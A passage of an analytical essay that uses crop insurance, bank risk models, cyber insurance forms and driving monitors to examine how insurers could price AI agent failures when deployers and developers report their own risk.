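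The insurer would use the first half of the results to build two price lists. One would rely on facts it could check independently of the model, such as the type of task, the amount at stake and the agent's permissions. The other would add the model's recalibrated confidence. The insurer would then use the second half of the results to test whether adding that confidence improved the pricing. Among tasks that the first list priced equally, those for which the model gave a lower risk should have produced clearly smaller claims. If they didn't, the insurer could stop collecting the model's estimates, even if they looked well calibrated.

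This trial is practical for ordinary failures. A retailer with 200 failures a year could measure an AUROC of 0.7 to within about 0.04. Large, expensive tasks need a separate result, and they produce few failures. In the earlier example, about one of a deployer's ten large tasks failed each year. To measure the AUROC on these tasks to within 0.05, the insurer would need about 130 failures, or a year of data from 130 similar deployers. A new model might be released before the year is over. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and to collect 130 large failures in that time, the insurer would need nearly 800 deployers using the same model.

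## What happened when farmers' own yield records set crop insurance premiums

AI insurers have not yet run a trial like that, but American crop insurance has been priced from farmers' own figures for decades. The federal government has insured farmers against poor harvests since 1939, and in the 1980s it began to tie each farm's cover to its past yields. Private companies sell the policies. The Risk Management Agency (RMA), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), sets the rates, and the government takes on much of the companies' risk. Premiums for 2025 came to $16.8 billion, according to the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Nationwide Summary* (2026), and the government paid $10.6 billion of that.

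### How one record sets both cover and price

A farmer reports the harvest per acre each year, and the average of the last four to ten reports becomes the farm's official yield. The farmer chooses to insure between 50% and 85% of that yield. With an official yield of 100 bushels of corn an acre and 75% coverage, the guarantee is 75 bushels an acre. If the farm harvests 60, the policy pays for the missing 15. The most popular policies now insure revenue instead of bushels, but they use the same record.

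At first, the programme charged every farm in an area the same rate. Reed and Skees (1985), in *Rate-Making for Farm-Level Crop Insurance*, showed why this would drive away the most productive farms. In twelve years of records from 54 farms in northern Illinois, they found no sign that yields varied more on farms with higher averages. Suppose every farm's yield has a standard deviation of 25 bushels an acre. With 75% cover, a farm that averages 65 bushels can expect claims of 3.88 bushels an acre each year, while one that averages 130 can expect only 1.14. If both paid the same percentage of their guaranteed yield, set to cover the first farm's expected claims, the second would pay about 7.8 bushels an acre for cover worth 1.14.

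In 1985 the programme therefore began to discount premiums on some crops for farms with higher yields. This made the rates more accurate, but it also let a false record help a farmer twice. The table applies Reed and Skees's method to farms with 75% cover and premiums equal to an honest farm's expected claims. All figures are in bushels an acre.

| Farm | Guarantee | Premium | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
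| Averages 100, reports 100 | 75 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Averages 120, reports 120 | 90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Averages 100, reports 120 | 90 | 1.40 | 5.76 |

A farmer who exaggerates pays a third less than before and can expect almost three times as much in claims. In the refund example, a false report lowered the retailer's premium but left its claims at $400,000. An AI performance guarantee would be more like the farm policy if the insurer set the guaranteed accuracy from the customer's own test results.

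Some farmers inflated their yield histories, and GAO's *Crop Insurance* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, describes a criminal case in which two insurance agents helped them do it. But honest records tend to understate what a farm can expect to grow. Corn yields on the farms Reed and Skees studied rose by about two bushels a year, so a ten-year average lagged roughly ten bushels behind the expected yield. For a farm expecting 100 bushels, this lag cuts expected claims from 2.08 bushels to 1.34.

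### Who bought the cover

An insurer with accurate yield records can still attract farmers who are riskier than their records suggest, because farmers know things about next year's crop that an average of past yields leaves out. Just, Calvin and Quiggin (1994) tested for this in *Adverse Selection in Crop Insurance*, using a national survey of corn and soybean growers for 1988. Interviewers asked farmers what yield they expected and how likely they were to fall well short of it. The researchers matched the answers to insurance records and calculated how much each farmer could expect to gain or lose from a policy, leaving aside the benefit of lower risk.

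Corn growers who bought insurance could expect to gain $1.92 an acre after paying their share of the premium, while those who didn't could have expected to lose $0.65 an acre by buying it. Just and colleagues attribute the $2.57 difference to adverse selection, but the $1.92 averages several kinds of policy and the $0.65 covers only one. Within the same kind of policy, the difference was $1.60 at 65% coverage and $7.62 at 75%. These estimates are rough because only 26 insured farms bought the 65% policy and 16 bought the 75% policy, but the soybean results show a difference in the same direction.

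Farmers expected corn yields 18 to 20 bushels above their official ones, mainly because of the lag in the records. The records therefore made insurance a worse deal for nearly everyone, though buyers lost $1.42 to $3.34 an acre less from this than non-buyers would have, across the policies compared. Without the subsidy, neither buyers nor non-buyers would have gained from insurance on average. Some of the gap between expected and official yields may have been optimism, because the expected yields were the farmers' own forecasts. In the published version, Just and colleagues (1999) concluded that farmers bought insurance mostly for the subsidy or because they knew their risk was underpriced, and only a little because they disliked risk.

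Raising premiums doesn't solve the problem. Goodwin (1993), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Demand for Multiple Peril Crop Insurance*, estimated that when premiums rose by 10%, Iowa corn growers insured about 3% fewer acres and cut cover per acre by about 7%. Riskier farmers responded less, according to a summary by the USDA Economic Research Service. So an insurer that raises its rates to cover its losses loses mainly its safer customers, as in the earlier example of retailers with reliable agents.

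These studies describe a much smaller programme than today's. Babcock and Hart point out that farmers insured 42% of corn acres in 1989 and 77% in 2004, so buying insurance is probably a weaker sign of a farm's risk than it once was. But farmers still choose how much cover to buy. *Information Asymmetries in Insurance*, a study of crop insurance in the Philippines that assigned cover partly at random, found both adverse selection and moral hazard. Farmers also chose cover partly based on how they expected to behave once insured. An AI insurer would face the same problem if a retailer bought more cover because it planned to dismiss its checkers.

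Premiums may still be wrong for whole regions. *Cashing in on Crop Insurance* (2026), from Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group critical of the subsidies, finds that claims in Illinois, Iowa and Indiana routinely fall short of what farmers pay, while claims in Texas and Oklahoma almost always exceed it. Since the government pays about 63% of premiums, farmers should get back roughly $2.70 for each dollar they spend if rates are accurate. If a state's farmers regularly get back less than $1, either the state has had a long run of good weather or they are paying too much. Rates have to allow for rare, severe droughts, so even ten years of claims can't fully distinguish these explanations.

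### Moving bushels between fields

Farmers can insure some of their fields separately, which allows a fraud called yield switching. Suppose two fields of equal size are each guaranteed 75 bushels an acre and each yield 80, so no payment is due. If the farmer reports 40 on the first field and 120 on the second, the total still matches the sales receipts, but the policy pays for 35 bushels an acre on the first field.

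A farmer who hid part of the harvest would also collect, but the low report would reduce the farm's future guarantees. Switching bushels between fields avoids this reduction. Suppose both fields had ten-year averages of 100 bushels and 75% cover, and this year's yield replaces a year of 100. After honest reports of 80, each guarantee would fall to 73.5. If the farmer instead reported 40 and 120, the guarantees would be 70.5 and 76.5, which average the same. The farmer could later move bushels in the opposite direction and claim on the field with the higher guarantee. A law passed in 2000 made low reports reduce future guarantees by less, because it let farmers replace very bad years in their records with 60% of the county's average yield.

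Atwood, Robison-Cox and Shaik (2004), in *A Statistical Examination of Yield Switching Fraud in the Federal Crop Insurance Program*, calculated the most profitable amount of crop for a farmer to falsely report as coming from another field. In their cotton example, the fine is twice the false claim, and the chance of detection rises to 50% as the farmer switches more of the crop. The farmer gains most by switching about half of one field's crop, with a 26% chance of detection. Under Chen's formula for the smallest fine that deters a false report, a fine of twice the claim is too small whenever the chance of detection is below 50%.

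Atwood and colleagues then looked for farms where one field did far better than expected from county yields while another did far worse, with the two changing places in later years. They repeated the test with each year left out in turn, so that a single hailstorm would not make a farm look suspicious. The test flagged 10,256 of 206,952 farmers, or about 5%. The share ranged from 2.3% of Nebraska sorghum growers to 13.7% of Alabama cotton growers. They estimated the cost of this switching at $122 million between 1993 and 1997, around 3% of all claims.

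A flag does not prove fraud, since in simulations the test wrongly flagged about as many honest farmers as it missed cheats. But in 58 of the 67 combinations of state and crop, farmers with more suspicious records tended to buy more cover, as one would expect if they planned to claim. In the journal version, Atwood and colleagues (2006) treat their estimates as lower bounds because the method could not detect some practices, such as switching between related farmers who held separate policies or hiding crops altogether.

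The GAO report gives the example of an irrigated cotton farm in west Texas that generally had a guarantee of about 700 pounds an acre on each field.

| Field | 2001 yield (pounds an acre) | 2002 yield | 2003 yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1,419 | 113 | 184 |
| 102 | 156 | 1,769 | 366 |
| 103 | 208 | 230 | 1,523 |
| 104 | 303 | 387 | 183 |
| 105 | Not insured | 445 | 166 |
| Insurance payment | $539,233 | $450,077 | $639,457 |

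Each year a different field had an excellent harvest while all the others failed. In September 2003 a government inspector visited field 101 just before harvest and found that the cotton looked good, but the insurer still paid a claim based on a harvest of 184 pounds. RMA later decided there wasn't enough evidence for a penalty. The insurer inspected the fields before the 2004 harvest, and the farm made no claim that year.

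Insuring all the fields together would have reduced the payout even if nobody had investigated. If the fields were the same size, a single policy with a 700-pound guarantee would have paid a little less than half as much on the same reports. But under that policy, an honest farmer who lost one field to hail might receive nothing.

### What inspections found

Since 2001 a university research centre has searched RMA's data for unusual claims, and the farmers it identifies can expect inspections the following season. RMA estimated that this had saved $1.16 billion by 2015. An RMA official quoted by Esri, a mapping software company, later put the savings at more than $1.75 billion.

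The USDA Office of Inspector General's *RMA's Utilization of Contracted Data Mining Results*, an audit from December 2017, warns that nobody had validated the Risk Management Agency's (RMA's) method of estimating savings. In 2002, for example, RMA found that claims by the listed farmers had fallen from $234 million to $122 million, and it counted the whole difference as savings. But farmers get onto the list because of unusually large claims, and many would have claimed less the next year anyway. RMA later adjusted its figures for crop prices and local growing conditions, but an official told the auditors that the method might still not account for declines that would have happened anyway. The amounts identified or recovered are smaller than the estimated savings. RMA's *Program Compliance and Integrity Annual Report to Congress* lists $15 million in findings and other recoveries for 2006,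 and about $41 million in costs avoided.

The audit also offers a rare comparison of government and insurer inspections. From 2012, government offices inspected half of the listed policies and the insurers inspected the other half, and much of the split was random. In both 2015 and 2016, government staff found more than 100 cases, over 5% of their inspections, in which a farmer's crop looked different from others nearby. The insurers found no fraud or abuse. They told the auditors that their visits deterred cheating, but government visits should have deterred it too.

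A more likely explanation is that the insurers had little to gain. GAO found that they could transfer to the government up to 85% of the premiums and claims on their riskiest policies. In 2003 they did this with about 47% of the policies on the inspection list, compared with 19% of all policies. One insurer paid a claim of more than $500,000 to a farmer it considered a frequent source of questionable claims, because a legal fight would have cost more. Weil's proposal to have insurers inspect AI developers also depends on insurers having enough to gain, so a regulator would need to know how much of each loss the insurer keeps.

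Government inspectors completed only 64% of the inspections that RMA requested between 2001 and 2004. RMA identified about 3,000 suspicious claims a year in that period but imposed only 114 penalties in total. Atwood and colleagues mention unpublished research suggesting that when a form of cheating goes undetected, it becomes more common in the same area in later years.

### Longer records

One remedy is to average more years, which reduces the effect of luck. If a field's yield has a standard deviation of 25 bushels, a four-year average is typically off by 12.5 bushels and a ten-year average by about 8. But a longer record is slower to reflect change. If yields rise two bushels a year, a ten-year average lags by about 10 bushels and a twenty-year average by about 20.

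This lag can be costly when yields fall, as it was with wheat growers in Oregon and Washington. Many had left their fields empty every other year to store moisture, which raised yields by up to a third. In the late 1990s they began planting every year but kept the guarantees they had earned under the old method, because RMA had stopped recording which method each farmer used. A field that once yielded 40 bushels might now yield 30. With 75% cover, the guarantee based on the old record was also 30 bushels, so any harvest below the new normal produced a claim. An accurate record would have given a guarantee of 22.5 bushels.

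The growers could report every harvest honestly and still have far too much coverage. RMA began to insure the two methods separately in 2004 but expected the old yields to affect guarantees until about 2014. A retailer could create the same problem in a day by replacing its AI model. A long record of failures would make the problem worse unless the insurer knew which model had produced each failure.

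### Policies that ignore the farm's own harvest

In 1949 the agricultural economist Harold Halcrow proposed paying farmers according to the average yield in their area. A farmer can't do much to change a county's average, so there is almost nothing to gain from a false report or a neglected crop. Mario Miranda, another agricultural economist, developed the idea in 1991 by dividing a farm's yield into two parts:

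farm yield = farm average + β × (area yield − area average) + e

Here β measures how strongly the farm's yield moves with the area's, and e is whatever affects that farm alone. An area policy can protect against changes the farm shares with the area, but not against e. A farmer who loses a crop to hail gets nothing if the neighbours have a good year. If the correlation between farm and county yields is 0.7, the best hedge based on county yields removes only 49% of the variance in the farm's yields (0.7²).

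Few farmers buy area cover by itself. In 2025, stand-alone policies on area yields brought in $4.3 million in premiums, compared with $9.8 billion for the main policy based on each farm's own record. Many more farmers buy area cover on top of a farm policy, especially when the government pays for most of it. Agri-Pulse's *Bigger subsidies sweeten crop insurance options for farmers facing tight margins* reports that one such add-on grew from about 15 million acres in 2024 to more than 60 million in 2025, after its subsidy rose to 65%. *2026 Area Add-On Insurance Purchases by US Farmers* (Zulauf, Monaco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the subsidy on area add-ons has since reached 80%. Between 2024 and 2026, the area of major crops covered by these add-ons grew by 146 million acres, and the annual subsidies for them grew by nearly $3 billion.

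Insurance that ignores a farm's own results has also spread where those results are hard to measure. RFD-TV's *Crop Insurance Participation Surges As Risk Management Needs Grow* reports that 561 million acres were insured in 2025. About 319 million of those acres had policies that pay according to a rainfall index. Most of this is grazing land, where nobody weighs a harvest. These policies paid out $2 billion and brought in $1.9 billion in premiums. For AI, an index might likewise be most useful where a deployer's failures often go unnoticed.

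### Paying safer customers to stay

Subsidies also address adverse selection, by making insurance cheap enough that safe farms buy it even at a price set for riskier ones. They probably explain much of the rise in participation since 1989. *Modeling changes in the U.S. demand for crop insurance during the 1990s* (Serra, Goodwin and Featherstone, 2003) found that Kansas farmers became less sensitive to premium rates as subsidies increased, although new revenue policies may also have contributed.

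In the AI refund market described earlier, retailers with expected losses of $200,000 left because the shared price was $500,000. A 60% subsidy would cut their price to $200,000 and keep them in the market. The government would pay the other $300,000 per retailer each year.

GAO objects that subsidies also shield high-risk farmers from higher premiums. The government pays a percentage of each premium, so the farms with the highest premiums receive the most money. In the AI example, a retailer that earned a $100,000 discount by making its agent safer would save only $40,000, because its subsidy would fall by $60,000.

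### What an AI insurer could test

An AI insurer would in some ways have better data than RMA, because a field produces one yield a year while the refund agent produces about 200 failures. But a buyer weighs and pays for most grain, which creates a record, whereas a failed AI task may leave none. Farmers also can't cause a drought, and comparing their harvests with their neighbours' shows how much damage the weather did. Atwood and colleagues' test relied on that comparison. Two retailers that use the same model may give it very different work, so a difference between their failure rates is harder to interpret.

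The closest AI equivalent of an area-yield policy would cover all retailers that use a given model to handle refunds, and would pay each of them when their average failure rate passed a set level. A retailer couldn't gain much by misreporting its own failures unless it handled a large share of all the refunds. But the developer could affect the average, so an independent body would have to compile it. Retailers would get nothing for failures caused by their own badly written instructions.

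This policy would cover the shared faults that private insurers most want to avoid. In the earlier example, a policy for model B that paid for average failures above 3 in 1,000 would pay nothing in ordinary years. In a year with the shared fault, when failures reach 101 in 1,000, it would pay every retailer $19.6 million. Federal crop insurance can survive a regional drought because the government backs it, and AI insurers would probably need similar support to sell this policy.

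An insurer could check whether AI deployers were behaving like the farmers by grouping them by the failure rate they reported and comparing claims with premiums in each group. If claims were highest relative to premiums among those who reported the lowest rates, those reports were too low. Part of this pattern would appear even if everyone were honest, because some deployers with few past failures were just lucky. The insurer would have to apply credibility weighting first and look for any remaining difference. To detect adverse selection, it would also need failure rates for uninsured deployers, which model providers might be able to supply.

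Switching could occur wherever one company insures several agents separately. Suppose a policy pays for each agent's failures above 250 a year, and two agents have 200 each. The company could claim for 100 failures by recording 50 under one agent and 350 under the other. An insurer could look for failures that repeatedly rose for one agent as they fell for another, or avoid the problem by applying a single threshold of 500 to their combined failures.

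The insurer could also audit some deployers at random and compare their later claims with those of deployers it didn't audit. RMA had no such comparison group when it estimated its savings from inspections, so it couldn't tell how much claims would have fallen anyway.

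## What happened when banks, companies and drivers supplied the data behind their own price

Large banks report probabilities from their own models. These are closer to what an AI insurer would get from a developer than a farmer's harvest report is, because someone else can weigh the harvest. A bank pays no premium based on these probabilities, but they help determine how much of its lending it must fund with shareholders' money, called capital. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks find it expensive, so a low estimate of risk saves them money.

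### Banks that grade their own loans

Under the first Basel agreement, in 1988, regulators put loans into a few broad classes. A bank lending €10 million to a company needed capital of 8% of the loan, or €800,000, however safe the company was. Banks could therefore earn more interest by lending to riskier companies without needing more capital.

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own estimates instead. The most important estimate was the probability that a borrower would default within a year. In the advanced version, banks also estimated how much they would lose after a default. A formula turned the estimates into a risk weight, and a weight of 50% would halve the capital for the €10 million loan to €400,000. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and banks had to check it against actual defaults every year.

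Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used the German reform to test whether banks reported honestly. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample chose the new system, but they made about half of the loans. These banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. They also reported default probabilities for the portfolios still awaiting approval, where the figures did not affect capital.

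Some companies borrowed from two of these banks at once, so Behn and colleagues could compare two estimates of the same company's risk in the same year, only one of which affected a bank's required capital. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, this cut the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The loans as a whole show the same pattern:

| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
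|---|---|---|
| Average reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew the true risk. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks understated risk the most where they benefited the most from doing so, such as when they were short of capital.

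The models that affected capital were nevertheless better at predicting which borrowers would default. In the terms used earlier for AI models, they had good discrimination but poor calibration. A supervisor could have corrected the average by scaling up every estimate, but the reported default probabilities stayed below actual default rates in all five years, despite the annual checks.

Behn and colleagues think the reform changed banks' incentives, which made their models less accurate. Outright lying probably wasn't the main cause, since banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. The error was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010.

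An AI insurer could repeat the German comparison as an experiment. It would ask every customer for a failure rate but tell a random half that the answer would not affect their premium. If both halves' agents failed equally often, but the reports that affected premiums averaged 25% lower, the insurer would know the average understatement, though not which customers had understated their rates.

Independent benchmarks may help too. The understatement was smaller for the few German companies rated by an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could easily spot when a bank's estimate was far out of line. In the United States, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared banks that had lent to the same borrower through a shared loan and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk.

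### Trading losses and a weak penalty

Banks also estimate how much they could lose by trading shares, bonds and currencies. The standard measure, value at risk, is a loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. From the late 1990s, regulators required a bank to hold capital of at least three times its ten-day value at risk. The multiplier rose if the bank's losses exceeded its daily value at risk five or more times in a year, and reached four if they did so ten times.

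That penalty is too small to deter a large understatement. Suppose a bank's true ten-day figure is $100 million, so it needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $50 million, it needs $150 million, or $200 million with the highest multiplier. A supervisor who saw that many breaches could order the bank to fix its model, but the multiplier alone would still leave the bank needing less capital than if it had reported honestly.

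Small understatements are hard to detect. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that understates its risk by 12% will lose more than its reported figure on two days in 100. It has a 44% chance of fewer than five such breaches in a year of 250 trading days. An accurate bank has an 11% chance of five or more, which would bring a penalty it doesn't deserve.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks, covering 2002 to 2013. A bank with accurate risk estimates should have about 0.63 breaches a quarter, meaning days when its trading losses exceed its estimate, and these banks averaged 0.54. But the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 during the crisis of 2007–2009, and 0.15 afterwards. An insurer that looked only at the whole period would have thought the estimates were accurate.

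Some of the increase came from the unexpected crisis. To separate this from deliberate underreporting, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. A bank that takes bigger risks when it is short of capital should also report a bigger value at risk, so honest reporting would not produce the extra breaches.

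Banks that had just passed their fifth breach had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below that threshold. They had already incurred much of the cost of extra supervision, so another breach mattered less to them. An AI insurer should therefore raise its charge with each unreported failure instead of imposing most of the penalty at one threshold.

The results also suggest that an insurer should worry most about customers that are short of money. A start-up with six months of cash gains a lot from a cheap policy today and may not exist when the penalty is due. An insurer can ask for customers' accounts and require more independent tests from those in financial trouble.

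Supervisors have since become stricter. *Severity over quantity*, by Beyer and Kund, reports that 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 led European supervisors to impose higher capital requirements because of faults in banks' models. The extra capital came to tens of billions of euros, while the European Central Bank's fines up to the end of 2020 totalled only €44.3 million. Beyer and Kund link the most serious faults mainly to poor handling of data, which may be carelessness. But if supervisors only restore the capital that an honest bank would have held, a bank can gain by deliberately underreporting its risk and loses little if caught. Regulators now also set minimum default probabilities and limit how far models can lower a bank's total requirement. An AI insurer could similarly cap the discount that a self-report can earn.

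### Letting a bank name its own limit

In *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995), the Federal Reserve asked for comments on a scheme in which a bank would name the capital it wanted to set aside for trading over the next few months, and would pay a penalty if it lost more. The scheme did not depend on the accuracy of the bank's model. Kupiec and O'Brien analysed it formally in *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (1997).

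Suppose each dollar of capital costs the bank c for the period, and each dollar of loss beyond the commitment K brings a fine of f. If L is the trading loss, the bank wants to minimise

cK + f × E[max(L − K, 0)]

Adding a dollar to K costs c and saves f whenever the loss is greater than K. The bank therefore does best when

P(L > K) = c ÷ f

If capital costs 2% a quarter and the fine is $2 for each excess dollar, the bank will choose a limit that it expects its losses to exceed in one quarter out of 100. This works like the scoring rules described earlier, except that the bank reveals the size of an unlikely loss instead of a probability.

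But the right fine depends on the bank. If capital costs another bank 4% a quarter, the same fine leads it to choose a limit it expects to exceed twice as often. Patrick Parkinson, a Federal Reserve official, pointed out in a 1998 commentary that regulators can't observe a bank's cost of capital or its investment opportunities well enough to set the fine. By then, Kupiec and O'Brien had accepted this. They had also accepted that a weak bank might ignore a fine because it would be insolvent and unable to pay.

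Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, also argued that shareholders would pay the fine but traders choose the risks, so a trader who wants to become a star may gamble anyway. Parkinson replied that capital rules based on banks' models had the same weakness. Those rules would not have saved Barings, a British bank ruined by trades its senior managers didn't know about.

Ten large banks tried precommitment for a year from October 1996, without real fines. Considine (1998), in *Pilot Exercise*, reports that none lost more than it had committed, and the banks concluded that the scheme was viable. But every bank made a trading profit in every quarter, so none would have broken even a commitment of zero. The banks generally committed much less than the existing rules would have required, and they wanted public disclosure to be the only penalty. Considine told American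 Banker after the first quarter that the banks had been conservative because they didn't want rivals or regulators to see them run through their capital. Because no bank had a quarterly loss, the pilot couldn't test whether that fear would be enough as the only penalty.

By 1998 international regulators were no longer actively considering precommitment, and most expected the rules based on banks' own models to work well. Begley and colleagues' results suggest that expectation was too optimistic, although they don't show that precommitment would have worked better.

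Precommitment may work better for routine AI failures than for bank trading. Suppose the retailer's policy covers every failed refund, and the retailer names a number of failures for the year. It pays a premium of $2,500 for each failure it names and a fine of $25,000 for each one beyond that number. It will choose a number it has a 10% chance of exceeding, which is about 218 if it expects 200 independent failures. Naming 100 instead would save about $295,000 in premium but add about $2.5 million in expected fines. That is a far stronger deterrent than the refund menu, under which the same lie costs $25,000.

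The fine is more than twelve times the cost of a failure, so the retailer has a strong reason to hide failures. After a shared fault like model B's, it would also owe about $250 million, which it may be unable to pay. Daripa and Varotto suggest a gentler penalty for a bank that breaks its commitment, which is to put it under fixed rules for several periods. An AI insurer could similarly spend two years setting the premium from independent tests instead of the retailer's own estimate.

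### A false answer on a cyber insurance form

Cyber insurers usually have applicants fill in a form about their security, and a senior employee may have to sign an attestation that the answers are true. Insurers often ask whether the company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. By 2022 most insurers required applicants to use it.

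In March 2022 the president of International Control Services (ICS), a small electronics manufacturer in Illinois, signed an attestation for the insurer Travelers. The policy began on April 4, and ransomware hit the company in May. Travelers sued in July to cancel the $1 million policy. According to Reed Smith (2022), a law firm, ICS had stated that it required multi-factor authentication for systems including email, remote access and servers. Travelers alleged that ICS used it only on the firewall and not to protect the servers, which the attackers had targeted.

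Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the two sides agreed in August to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. Each paid its own legal costs. No court decided whether the answers were false, so the case shows what an insurer can do about an attestation but not how often companies lie.

Rescission is a weak punishment for a company that could not have bought the policy honestly. Travelers said it would not have insured ICS if it had known the facts. If that is right, the policy ICS lost in August was one it could not have bought in April with an honest answer. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a $1 million loss in a year, and insurers discover half of all false answers when they receive a claim. By lying, the company gets a policy with an expected payout of $25,000 that it otherwise couldn't buy. The insurer would need to add a fine or a fraud claim to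 make the lie costly.

The threat works better against a company that lies only to get a discount. If the lie saves the same company $10,000 in premium, it still puts $25,000 of expected cover at risk. This assumes that insurers check the answers, which they have most reason to do when a claim is large. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* describes the ICS case as an example. False answers about small, routine losses could go unnoticed for years.

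Rescission can also hurt people who had no part in the application. The ICS agreement ruled out cover for any person or entity. If an AI deployer lied about its safeguards, there might be no insurance to pay customers harmed by its agent.

Cyber insurers increasingly supplement the form with security scores from companies that scan an applicant's systems over the internet for outdated software and exposed services. An applicant can't improve such a score just by ticking a box. But a scan covers mainly the systems that face the internet. It might show whether a company's remote login page requires a second code, but it could easily miss that internal servers lack this protection, which was the problem Travelers alleged.

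Evidence that these scores predict claims comes largely from companies that sell the scores and their insurance industry partners, who benefit if others trust the scores. An insurer could run its own test by recording applicants' scores for a year without using them to set premiums, then comparing them with claims. It would need many customers, because 1,000 customers with 20 claims would let it measure an AUROC of 0.65 only to within about 0.13. At that precision, the scores might be almost useless or quite good.

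### Credit records and driving monitors

American car insurers have used credit histories to predict claims since the mid-1990s. The resulting scores are unusually well tested, and customers don't write them themselves. According to *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a Federal Trade Commission report to Congress, the scores typically use late payments, bankruptcies, debts relative to credit limits, applications for new credit and the length of the credit history.

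The FTC found that the scores predicted both the number of claims and their total cost. Drivers in the lowest-scoring group were twice as likely to claim as those in the highest, according to insideARM, a trade publication. The data came from five insurers with 27% of the market. One of the five commissioners dissented because she distrusted the data and thought the methods were inadequate.

Nobody knows why the scores predict risk. The FTC considered several explanations and found too little evidence to choose between them. An insurer can still use the scores, but customers can't learn from them how to reduce their risk. For example, a driver who pays off a credit card may get a cheaper policy without driving any better.

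The scores also raise a fairness problem. Using them increased the average predicted cost of claims by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and reduced it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9% for Asians. When the FTC controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the increases were still 8.9% and 3.5%, so the scores did not predict claims mainly by acting as a proxy for race. The FTC tried but could not build a score that predicted claims equally well with smaller differences between groups.

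An AI insurer might use a similar score that draws on a deployer's unpaid bills or how quickly it installs software updates. These facts would be harder to fake than a stated failure rate. The insurer would still need many claims to learn whether these facts predicted losses, and a score based on a company's history could penalise new companies whose agents were reliable.

Some car insurers now measure driving directly. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer's voluntary programme that used a device in the car to record how customers drove. Safer drivers were more likely to join, and those who joined became 30% safer while the device was on. The NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) adds that volunteers' premiums fell and the insurer's profits rose.

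An insurer has to separate these two effects before it sets a lasting price. Suppose the average customer costs $700 a year in claims, and the volunteers would have cost $600 without the device. While it is on, they cost 30% less, or $420. If the insurer then removes the device, bases the premium on $420, and the drivers return to their old habits, it undercharges them by $180. An AI insurer would make the same mistake if it based a lasting premium on a trial period in which the deployer checked its agent's work more carefully than usual. Continuing to monitor would avoid this, and is probably easier with an agent whose actions are already logged than with a driver.

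In theory, adverse selection could unravel the unmonitored pool, as each group of safer drivers left for voluntary monitoring until almost everyone had joined. Jin and Vasserman found that customers were so reluctant to be monitored that the insurer had to offer large discounts, and an earlier abstract of their paper reports that the unmonitored pool did not unravel. An AI insurer therefore shouldn't assume that a deployer that refuses monitoring has something to hide, or that a small discount will persuade it to accept.

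Jin and Vasserman also modelled a rule that would let customers take their driving data to other insurers. In their model, the first insurer would earn less from the data and so offer smaller discounts. Fewer drivers would join, and customers would be worse off overall. A rule requiring AI insurers to share their customers' failure records could have the same drawback, although it would help new insurers estimate the risk of failures that no single company has seen often enough.

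### How AI failures compare

| What sets the price | Can the insured party improve it without reducing risk? | How quickly do outcomes test it? | What follows a false figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's default estimates | Yes, through choices in its model | Within a year, across thousands of loans | Supervisors may require more capital |
| Bank's value at risk | Yes, through choices in its model | Daily, but large losses are rare | Capital multiplier rises from three to at most four |
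| Cyber application form | Yes, with a false answer | Only after an attack | Insurer may cancel the policy |
| Driver's credit score | Yes, but this takes time and money | Over years, across many drivers | Lenders supply the record, so the driver has little to falsify |
| Driving monitor | Only for a while, by driving more carefully during monitoring | On every trip | Driver risks losing a discount |

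Routine agent errors, like bank loans, produce many outcomes. But this did not keep German banks' estimates accurate, because their capital requirement depended on the estimates and not on the defaults. An AI insurer can avoid this problem by agreeing at the start that recorded failures will change the premium. Under Chen's formula, the insurer also has to charge more than the unpaid premium when it finds a false report, because it won't find every one.

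Banks also find it hard to hide a default, because the borrower has stopped paying, while a retailer can leave a mistaken refund out of its log. If the insurer has no outside record of failures, a company's reports of routine errors are more like its answers on a cyber insurance application, which the insurer may check only after a large claim.

All of these problems are harder to solve for rare disasters. Supervisors could compare the banks' trading estimates with results every day, yet the estimates still looked cautious for five years before the financial crisis. Catastrophic AI risks have no such record against which to test a developer's estimate or an outsider's score. Rescission doesn't help either, because cancelling the policy of a developer that has just caused a catastrophe would leave the victims with even less compensation.

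Monitoring may still be worthwhile for these risks, because the drivers became safer while their insurer was watching. A developer might likewise maintain its safeguards better if an insurer or regulator could see when it switched them off. But the drivers knew that better driving would earn them a discount, and a developer would probably need a similar reward, or a legal duty, before it improved too.

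## Whether developers can be brought to disclose the risks they know of

Developers might disclose their risks without any legal duty if insurers treated silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed how this could work. In their models, a seller can prove what it knows at no cost, and buyers know it has the information. The seller may stay silent but can't forge a result.

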